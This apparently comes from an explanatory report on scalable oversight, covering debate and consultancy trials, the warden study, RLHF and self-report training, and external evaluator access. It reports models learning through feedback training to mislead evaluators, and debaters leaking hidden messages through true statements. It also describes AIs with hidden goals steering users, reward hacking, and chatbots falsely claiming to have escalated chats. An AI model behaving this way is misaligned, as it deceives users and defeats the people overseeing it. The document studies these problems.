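Blake Lemoine is the best-known expert to have concluded that a chatbot was a person. He worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation and began talking to LaMDA, an unreleased conversational model, in 2021 to test whether it produced discriminatory language. In 2022 he told Google's managers, and then the Washington Post, that it was sentient.

His reasons came from the conversations. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* summarises them as LaMDA's apparent ability to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. LaMDA told him it feared being turned off, and it changed his mind about one of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. "I know a person when I talk to it," he told the Post. He also said that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, and had then run experiments to support it.

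Google replied that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. It put him on leave and later fired him. Dreksler and colleagues write that some commentators outside the company called the claim premature, and others thought it a distraction from more pressing risks of AI. The linguist Emily Bender argued that people had not learned to stop imagining a mind behind text that machines generate mindlessly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the two Google executives who dismissed the claim, had written in The Economist that he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent. Two experts could therefore have a similar experience with the same model and draw different conclusions.

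When the Post's reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine said it was telling her what she wanted to hear. That explanation is plausible, but it applies equally to the answers that had convinced him.

Lemoine believed what LaMDA said about its feelings but not what it said about its past actions. In the transcript he published, he pointed out that it often described doing things he knew it could not have done, such as being in a classroom. He asked whether it realised that it was making up stories, and it answered that it was trying to empathise. He could reject the classroom story because of his technical knowledge, but that knowledge could not settle in the same way whether LaMDA had feelings, because scientists have no accepted test for that.

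People can also believe a chatbot's claim about itself without thinking it has a mind. Steven Adler could half believe ChatGPT's escalation claim in this way, just as someone can trust a "message sent" notice without thinking the phone is conscious.

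## Studies of experts judging more capable systems

A person who doubts an AI's work can often redo it, as a programmer does by rerunning the tests. *Scalable oversight* is the search for ways to check the work when the checker can't redo it, because the AI is more capable or the job is too large. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) write in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that such a method must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

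The judge's mistakes matter partly because companies train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. A rater who approves a wrong answer can therefore teach the model to give more answers like it.

A person judging a very capable system may have all the evidence on the screen and still be unable to follow it. An engineer who reads a chatbot's claim that a reviewer has a copy of the conversation can't check that claim either, but only because she lacks the evidence.

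To score a person judging a more capable system, researchers have to know the right answer while the judge doesn't. They can ask judges about subjects outside their field, hide a text from them, or use problems that a program can mark. Alternatively, they can choose questions with no single right answer and measure how far the AI influences the judge, as Anthropic did in October 2026.

### The analyst trial

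According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with whether one thing causes another.

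According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), each participant worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. They estimated what an advisory programme had achieved for the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending the programme. Their analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, according to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), participants could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare farms by adjusting for differences in their levels, or by *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much each group changed over time.

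For each of these decisions, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. A hidden system prompt told the agent to argue honestly for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data were clearly against it. Participants didn't know this. They chose the agent's option on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence.

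The team had registered four measurements in a public analysis plan, although KIberblick points out that they did so only after the first 17 participants had started.

| What the team measured | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | 72 percentage points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
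| Switching away from a side already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |

The 72 points and the 86% are the same result. People who follow the agent 86% of the time will choose option A about 86% of the time when the agent favours A and about 14% of the time when it favours B, a difference of about 72 points.

The effect on the final recommendation was not statistically significant (p = 0.069, above the usual cutoff of 0.05), but the agent may still have affected it. Each participant made four analytical decisions and only one recommendation, so the trial had much less data on the recommendation. The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the analytical decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on those decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst could therefore ignore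 the agent's advice on the final question and still give an answer that depended partly on coin flips.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not overreliance in the sense of accepting wrong output. An analyst with no strong view loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion. Switching is harder to explain by indifference, because these participants had already taken a side, but they may have heard a good argument and reasonably changed their minds. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or simply went along.

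In the trial, coin flips spread the agents' opinions evenly, but a commercial model may lean the same way for everyone who uses it. If a whole profession used such a model, the model's preferences could settle questions on which independent analysts would have disagreed, without anyone making a mistake that a reviewer could identify.

Afterwards, participants mostly remembered their decisions correctly. Over half thought they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

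Analysts who leave the agent out of their justifications aren't being dishonest. Someone who asks why an analyst used difference-in-differences wants the reason for choosing it, and researchers seldom name the colleague who suggested a method. But a supervisor who reads only the justifications can't tell which analysts weighed the options and which adopted the agent's reasons along with its choice. Models' explanations of their own answers have a similar weakness.

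These participants had professional technical skills and were working in their own field, so the trial is more relevant to engineers than the medical trials. However, they were judging the agent's advice about statistics, not its statements about itself. An engineer might argue with an agent about a regression but accept its account of a log without question, or do the reverse.

### The same mark under a different label

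Experts may also check identical work differently depending on who they think produced it. In an experiment reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside it showed which of the five answers were right.

About half of the teachers saw four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested mark of 5 was too harsh. The others saw one right answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggested mark was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a human colleague or to an AI system. They measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one, which would be 3 points for a teacher who kept the 5.

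| Suggested mark | Average error when a colleague had suggested it | Average error when an AI had suggested it |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

With the harsh mark, the AI label made teachers' corrections worse. The raw difference was 0.2 points, or about 14%, and it rose to 0.3 points, or 22%, after the researchers adjusted for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. The difference for the lenient mark was well within what chance could produce, so these experts were readier to defer to AI only when it was strict.

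Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to how able the teachers thought the AI was. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated human markers as more able than AI markers in both situations. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying their choices.

The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities, or rated their own technological literacy highly. Among teachers of science and technical subjects, it was small and could easily have been zero. These comparisons are shaky because some of the subgroup estimates have overlapping uncertainty ranges. If they hold up, they fit the evidence on overclaiming, in which feeling knowledgeable and being knowledgeable had different effects.

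The teachers had an answer key and were not judging a more capable system. Their only incentive was a 50-cent donation to charity. The experiment is useful because it isolates the effect of the label. Teachers left more of an error uncorrected because of the word "AI", even though on average they said they were slightly unwilling to let AI do their marking.

### How debate and consultancy work

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* as a way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger systems. An opponent clever enough to find the flaw in a false argument is meant to point it out, so that the judge only has to decide whether the flaw is real. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from only one side.

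A debate in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, goes like this:

1. The judge sees two statements, one true and one false, picks one and gives a confidence from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers assign one statement to each of two copies of the same model, here Claude Opus 4.5.
3. Both copies write an argument of up to 100 words at the same time, so that neither has the advantage of replying.
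4. They do this twice more, each time with the earlier rounds in front of them.
5. The judge reads the debate and chooses again.

A consultancy runs for the same number of rounds:

1. The researchers assign one statement, true or false, to a single copy of the model.
2. The model argues for it.
3. The judge asks questions and the model answers.
4. The judge chooses a statement.

Allan Brooks was in much the same position as a consultancy judge when he asked ChatGPT to prove that it had escalated his conversation.

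Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. One set of questions concerned supersonic aircraft. Someone who believes that these aircraft never existed will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s only encouraged exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. The team designed the study so that about half of the judges started with a mistaken general belief of this kind. They collected 507 judgments across five experiments with people.

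| Judges and method | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People, debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

Debate helped people judge more accurately, but consultancy did not. The gain was real but modest, since people ended at 57.6% accuracy and random guessing would give 50%. The debate judges also started about ten points lower than the consultancy judges, which left them more room to improve. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carries over to related questions, but a p-value of 1.0 gives no statistical support for that.

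For AI judges weaker than the debaters, the results were mixed, and the paper's title is slightly stronger than its evidence. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, possibly by chance. In most of the other settings, debate brought the AI judges no comparable gain. The AI judges in the table were right far more often than the human judges, both before and after debate, but the two groups are not directly comparable because the researchers deliberately balanced the humans' starting beliefs and not the models'.

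Earlier experiments had also produced mixed results. Debate tended to beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but its advantage shrank or vanished when the judge could see everything. So debate works partly by bringing evidence to the judge. It could do that for a claim about a review queue only if one of the debaters had access to the queue.

### When the judge's verdict trains the model

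Judging a model's answers is harder if the model has already learned what the judge finds convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) demonstrated this with models given ordinary training on human feedback. The training made the models no better at answering reading questions or writing programs, but it made them better at convincing people, though nobody had trained them to deceive. Evaluators with a few minutes to check each answer approved wrong ones more often than they had before the training, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Those models were far weaker than current ones, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but any training that rewards approval could have the same effect.

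Later work has tried to give the judge more help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (May 2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate produces more accurate labels for training. One AI model, the *proposer*, solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle. Another, the *critic*, said whether it agreed, and the two argued for their positions. The judge, always a weaker AI model, then decided whether the solution was right. The consultancy version left out the critic.

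Plain accuracy would flatter a judge that approves everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, that judge is 70% accurate and useless. The team therefore used *macro-F1*. For each verdict, "right" and "wrong",

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "right" and "wrong" separately, *precision* is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the solutions of that kind that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong". The judge that approves everything has an F1 of about 0.82 for "right" and zero for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

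Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debaters and judge, and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the judges' rate of approving wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected hardly any more correct ones. For training, this is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct solutions, because approving a flawed solution teaches the model that the flaw is acceptable.

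Elasky and colleagues think that debate helps if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks what the critic says. Neither condition held in the unsuccessful pairings. Those judges checked far less once a critic joined in, and they summarised its disagreement as if it were testimony. This is a familiar mistake, though here the judges making it were models. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one independent critique may be enough.

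Carro and colleagues didn't train a model with these labels, but they cite two other 2026 studies that trained models through debate. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less *reward hacking* than standard training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns high ratings without doing the task properly. Debate seems to reduce, but not remove, the problem that Wen's team found.

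If a chatbot claimed to have escalated a conversation, a critic model without access to the logs could still help by pointing out that the chatbot has no tool for doing so. But if neither model had information about the product's tools, the critique would make the transcript longer without helping the user check the claim.

### True statements that mislead

Debate is meant to reward honest arguments, but a debater can usually choose among many of them. Holland and colleagues argued in September 2026 that a debater can win with true claims while using their selection, order and framing for some other purpose. They separate the *task objective*, such as winning the debate, from a *latent objective*, which is any further effect the debater wants to have. Among the strategies that win often enough, the debater picks the one that best serves the latent objective, and the judge, who still reaches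 the right verdict, has no reason to object.

Their mathematical result concerns a narrow version of this, a protocol in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities, the other may challenge any of them, and the judge checks only a challenged report, with some tolerance for error. If the true probability is 50% and the judge tolerates errors of up to two percentage points, the first debater could report 51% to signal a hidden "yes" or 49% to signal a hidden "no" and never lose a challenge. Each such report reveals very little, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

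This paper proves a result about information leaking through a debate. It cites other work for the observation that framing can mislead people, which is part of its motivation. The analyst trial is better evidence of how honest advocacy can affect an expert. Its agents had instructions not to falsify anything, and their arguments still determined most of the analysis.

A chatbot's claims about oversight can easily be true and still mislead. For example, "Conversations may be reviewed by trained staff" is true of many chatbots. But if a chatbot writes it right after a user has begged for someone to look at the conversation, the user may well conclude that someone will. An expert who checked the sentence against the company's published policy would find it accurate.

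### Could models do the judging instead?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It provides some evidence against companies replacing experts with AI judges for this difficult kind of judgment, even if the experts are this easy to influence.

Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. They scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident in their scores and put the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, narrowly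 above chance, and the other models did no better than chance.

Some of the models' failures were crude. Swapping the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to.

The test measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts are right. A model with better judgment than any of the ten researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. The human score also depends on careful selection. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, about what coin flips would produce. About 17% of their disagreements arose because one of them had misread the proposal. Baig and colleagues have a good case that the models they tested can't replace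 experienced researchers on this task, but a much weaker case that those researchers are reliable.

Giving a human judge an AI assistant has risks too. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people checked an AI's answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions. They were right 62.5% of the time when working alone, 61.7% with one AI assistant and 64.5% with another. Overall accuracy changed little because people with help did better where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong, catching 20.6% of its mistakes compared with 36.7% for people working alone.

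### Three judges and one misleading cue

Another obvious remedy is to use more judges. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

Suppose three judges each miss 30% of false claims, and a false claim is accepted only if all three miss it. If their errors are independent, they accept 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of false claims. But if the same cue, such as an invented alert number, leads all three to miss the same claims, the second and third judges catch nothing the first missed, and 30% are still accepted.

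Most real panels would fall between these extremes. For example, if a fifth of false claims carry a cue that fools every judge, and each judge independently misses 12.5% of the rest, each judge still misses 30% overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125).

| How the judges' errors are related | False claims that all three miss |
|---|---|
| Independent | 2.7% |
| A fifth of false claims carry a cue that fools everybody | 20.2% |
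| One cue causes all the errors | 30% |

In the middle case, even a hundred judges would miss 20% of false claims. Someone who tested the judges one at a time would find the same 30% in every row, so they couldn't tell which row applied.

The rule for combining verdicts also matters. If a majority must object to block a claim, three independent judges let through 21.6% of false claims. If any one judge can block a claim, they let through only 2.7%, but they also block more true claims. If each judge wrongly objects to 10% of true claims, the three together block about 27% of them.

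Agents' opinions can lead experts who work separately to the same answer. Suppose that three analysts each use an agent that leans towards the same option, and that each independently follows it 86% of the time, as in Anthropic's trial. All three will choose that option about 64% of the time (0.86³), compared with 12.5% if they had each tossed a coin. A manager who saw three experts agree would naturally take that as confirmation, even though much of the agreement came from the agents.

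When several engineers read the same false claim about a review queue, their errors are unlikely to be independent, because they all see the same confidently worded sentence and none of them can see the queue. A colleague with access to the log would help more than any number of additional readers.

Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when groups of people watched a debate and then cast weighted votes, the best result for any of their human judges. None of the group methods significantly improved the AI judges, even in larger panels, possibly because the judges shared errors. Discussion could also make judgments worse. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one, even when those who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in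 panels of different kinds of judges.

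## Trials of ways to reduce unwarranted belief

Extra readers add little when they all make the same mistake, so most researchers have looked for ways to help the first reader. The easiest remedy changes only the point at which a person sees the AI's answer.

### Deciding first and checking cheaply

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested *cognitive forcing*, or interrupting a quick decision so that a person has to think. They had 199 people swap ingredients to cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. The three groups combined followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice and an explanation straight away, though they still followed some of it. People who like effortful thinking benefited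 most. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this approach with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether the AI was right or wrong. This looks more like a general reluctance to agree than a better ability to tell when the AI was wrong. Recording a first reading didn't make the task take longer, but it led the radiologists to reject more good advice.

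Later trials suggest that committing to an answer before seeing the AI's view offers only partial protection. The dermatologists who used CORA answered first and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when the system was wrong. Many of the analysts working with Claude Code took a side and later switched. Neither trial had a comparison group that saw the AI's view first, so neither can show how much committing first helped.

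An engineer could use the same method on a claim about a backend. Before asking the chatbot, she would write down how likely she thinks it is that a reviewer has the conversation. If she writes 2% and her estimate rises to 60% after she reads the reply, she can ask what in the reply justified the change. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it takes only a few seconds.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) studied the effort of checking an AI's suggestions in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Across five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route much quicker to check. They helped less when they were hard to follow. On this account, people can check but don't when it seems to take more effort than it's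 worth, so an explanation has to make errors easier to see.

In the maze experiments, a larger bonus for correct answers reduced overreliance. Incentives help less when checking is impossible. An engineer who stands to lose money over a claim about a review queue still can't see the queue, so an incentive can at most make her more willing to say she doesn't know. That effect may be small, since people with AI advice in the film-question experiments rarely declined a question even when paid.

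Warnings and general training have not been enough on their own. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong, and the physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on language models, yet wrong advice still misled both groups. Neither experiment had a comparison group without the warning or the course, so both may have helped somewhat. Teaching people a specific check, such as asking how a fact could have reached the model's context window, might work better. It would help them judge which claims to doubt, whereas a general warning only makes them warier of everything.

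### A second model that watches the first

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy that requires less of the user. A *warden* is a second language model that reads a conversation as it happens and can send the user private advice. It can't block or change anything the first model writes, and it doesn't see that model's hidden reasoning.

The 120 participants, recruited online, each talked to an AI in four situations: hiring one of two candidates, giving a coding agent access to files, choosing a business strategy and investing in a fund. In two of these, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired or gaining access to the user's whole home directory. In half of the conditions, a weaker model, called a warden, watched the AI.

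People made the choice the adversary wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The drop was 45 percentage points for investment, 39 for file access, 38 for the business strategy and 19 for hiring, where it was not statistically significant.

When the AI had no hidden goal, the warden reduced how often people made the appropriate choice by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, it wrongly flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths as steering, and in the investment task it flagged advice to maximise expected returns as possible manipulation. Some of this caution did no harm, because users who refused the coding agent access to a folder typically offered to upload the files it needed.

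Whether a warden is worth using depends on how common manipulation is. If a share *p* of conversations involves an adversary, a warden prevents about 35*p* bad decisions and about 8.6(1 − *p*) good ones per 100 conversations. If both count equally, the warden does more good than harm only when *p* is above about 20%. If a manipulated decision does ten times as much harm as a lost good one, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. The experiment set *p* at 50%, which favors wardens much more than ordinary office use would.

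People may also believe the warden too readily. Participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5, although they had little experience of such systems. The lost good decisions are evidence that some of them followed it when it was wrong. Wachowiak and colleagues also don't yet know whether the content of the warnings or the mere presence of a watcher changed people's minds. If presence alone is enough, a warden would appear almost as effective even if its warnings were useless.

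In a much larger simulation, language models played the users. Adversaries succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with a weak warden and 10.8% with one as capable as the adversary. Telling the simulated users to be sceptical worked nearly as well as some of the wardens. A warden therefore doesn't need to be as capable as the system it watches, at least for spotting pressure and one-sided argument. Simulated users were a poor guide to real ones, so the percentages shouldn't be taken literally.

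A warden reads the same conversation as the user, so it can't see a review queue either. Like the critic in a debate, it could help check a claim such as "I have flagged this chat for review" only if it had an accurate list of the chatbot's tools.

### Training a model to say what influenced it

Researchers can also change the model itself. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, October 2026) described a way to train a model to report whether its answer depended on something in its context, such as a user's suggestion or a tool's output. Researchers can test whether the answer did depend on that information by removing it and seeing whether the answer changes.

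1. The model answers a question with the information present, and adds a line saying what it relied on.
2. It answers the same question four more times without the information.
3. If the first answer matches what the information pointed to, and at most one of the four reruns gives that answer, the information was *influential*. If three or four reruns give it anyway, or the first answer didn't match, it was not. Where exactly two reruns agree, the team drops the case.
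4. The team replaces only the "relied on" line with the correct one and trains the model on the result.

A good report names the information that influenced the model and omits the rest. The score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the model's success rates at naming and omitting, so a model that always or never credits the user gets 0.50.

Without such training, current models do badly. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on user suggestions. Nine of them credited the suggestion in no more than 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini credited it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference, so the credit was very weak evidence that the suggestion had changed the answer.

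Training raised the scores of four small open models to between 0.85 and 0.90 on the main test. The gains varied with the source of the information, as these scores for two of the models show.

| Source of the information | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-14B before | Qwen3-14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
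| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Claimed expertise (not in training) | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Note in the system prompt (not in training) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The last row matters most for claims about the backend, because companies put much of a model's information about its own product in the system prompt. Anthropic's researchers also used the system prompt to hide the instructions that made Claude Code favour one analysis over another. After this training, a model's answer to an analyst might mention the influence of her own suggestion but omit the hidden instruction. Zhou's team hasn't yet tried including system-prompt notes in the training, so this gap may be easy to close.

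The trained Qwen3-8B was still wrong in 339 of 2,121 cases, about one in six. In 32 of the 50 omissions the team read, the model presented a borrowed answer as its own knowledge. Training on user suggestions alone made reports about tool outputs worse. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.72 to 0.53, apparently because the model had learned to credit either users or nobody. A model taught to admit an influence in its hidden reasoning still did no better than chance at admitting it in the answer people read.

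The reports don't require introspection. The model may have learned which questions it tends to get wrong without a hint, and it could use that to guess when a hint mattered. This makes little difference to a user as long as the report is accurate.

Nobody has tested how people respond to these statements. Zhou and colleagues warn that people may take "relied on: none" as a guarantee that the answer is entirely the model's own. That reading is often right for a trivia question, and the statement then makes the answer more useful. But when the answer is "this chat has been flagged", the same statement should discredit it, because information about a flag can't come from the model alone. Users have to understand this to read the statement correctly, and those most likely to understand it have the least need for the statement.

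Developers also write rules about how their models should describe themselves. Anthropic asks Claude, in its constitution, to be honest about what it did and didn't do. OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of intended behaviour, includes a rule against misleading users. Such rules take little effort to write, and they give outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but how well they work is unclear. GPT-6.1 Sol made no false reports of completed actions in 5,860 replies, which is encouraging, but better general ability could explain this as easily as a rule could. A model also can't follow such a rule if it lacks accurate information about which tools it has.

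### Records instead of self-reports

All of these remedies are meant to help people better judge what a model says, but a record of what happened can make that judgment unnecessary. The statement "I have flagged this chat for review" contains several claims, and each would need different evidence to confirm or refute it.

| What would have to be true | What would settle it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
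| The model has some way to flag a chat | The list of tools in the product as it runs | The company that runs the product |
| The model used it in this chat | The record of the tool request and the software's response | The same company; some products show it to the user |
| The chat is waiting for review | An entry in the queue with the chat's identifier and a time | The company whose staff do the reviewing |
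| A person has read it | The log of who opened the transcript | The same company |

The chat could be in the queue even if the model's statement is false, because a classifier may have put it there without the model's involvement. The statement could also be true when the chat is not in the queue, if the model made a request and the software rejected it.

OpenAI needed only the information in the first row to answer Steven Adler. ChatGPT had no function for escalating any conversation, so OpenAI didn't have to look up Brooks's. A company could publish whether its chatbot has such a function and keep that information up to date, which would answer the question for every user without revealing anything about individual reviews. Disclosing the information in the lower rows is riskier, because telling users when a chat has been flagged would also show people misusing the product which attempts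 had been noticed.

If a company offers escalation, its review system, rather than the model, could generate a receipt for the user on a page outside the chat. European users can also request a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, which data protection law entitles them to receive, normally within a month. It is less certain that the copy would include review flags, and a company might argue that disclosing them would weaken its defences.

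Engineers who build their own agents are in a much better position to check what the agents say. Their software carries out the model's requests, so they have the evidence in the first two rows of the table. Jason Lemkin and Jer Crane were customers of other companies' tools and had only part of this evidence. When an agent says it sent an alert, a team that runs its own agent can look for the request in the log instead of relying on the agent's account. Keeping the log takes storage, creates some privacy risk and requires the discipline to keep it somewhere the agent can't edit.

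Records can also settle which model wrote an answer, as the labels in ChatGPT and Claude do. These labels cost the user nothing, but the user has to trust the company to apply them correctly. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how to test a supplier without that trust. The tester collects replies from the supplier's service and from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts, and measures how different the two sets are:

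difference = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. The tester shuffles the replies between the two sets many times, recalculating each time, to find out how far from zero the result could be by chance. With about ten replies per prompt, the method detected a typical altered model 77% of the time. In a test of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave replies that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released.

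A service's replies can differ from those of a trusted copy even if the supplier hasn't swapped the model, because compressing a model to save money changes its replies, and a different setting can too. Outsiders also don't have a trusted copy of GPT-6 or Claude to test against. They could still detect a change by comparing the service's current replies with last month's, but they couldn't identify the new model this way. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret for a chatbot with a router and a hidden prompt that changes often.

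### What the law and outside evaluators can check

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to disregard the system's output, stop the system, and stay aware of their possible tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and judging creditworthiness, so the article usually doesn't cover ordinary chatbot conversations.

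The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed this to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Judging by the trials, awareness is also one of the weaker remedies. The Act's separate logging requirements may do more for oversight, because regulators can demand the logs. Those requirements don't give the person in the conversation a similar right to see a review queue.

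Some AI companies have begun voluntarily giving outsiders internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The company reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the private material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace.

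A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), adds that Anthropic can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's first results under close access came three weeks later, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The access clearly helped, since a reader of the public report alone could hardly have reached the second conclusion.

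Readers can't check most of the reasoning, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas the October terms allowed redactions only in narrow categories, perhaps because the assessment came under a different agreement. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had occurred. The public therefore has to trust METR on much of this, but METR has seen the evidence and has a reputation to lose, unlike a chatbot describing its own backend.

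OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that they can use resources including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on the assessment. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed. Goodfire will examine models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

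The terms of Transluce's access are the easiest to assess because it published them in detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to selected internal tests for deception and manipulation. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

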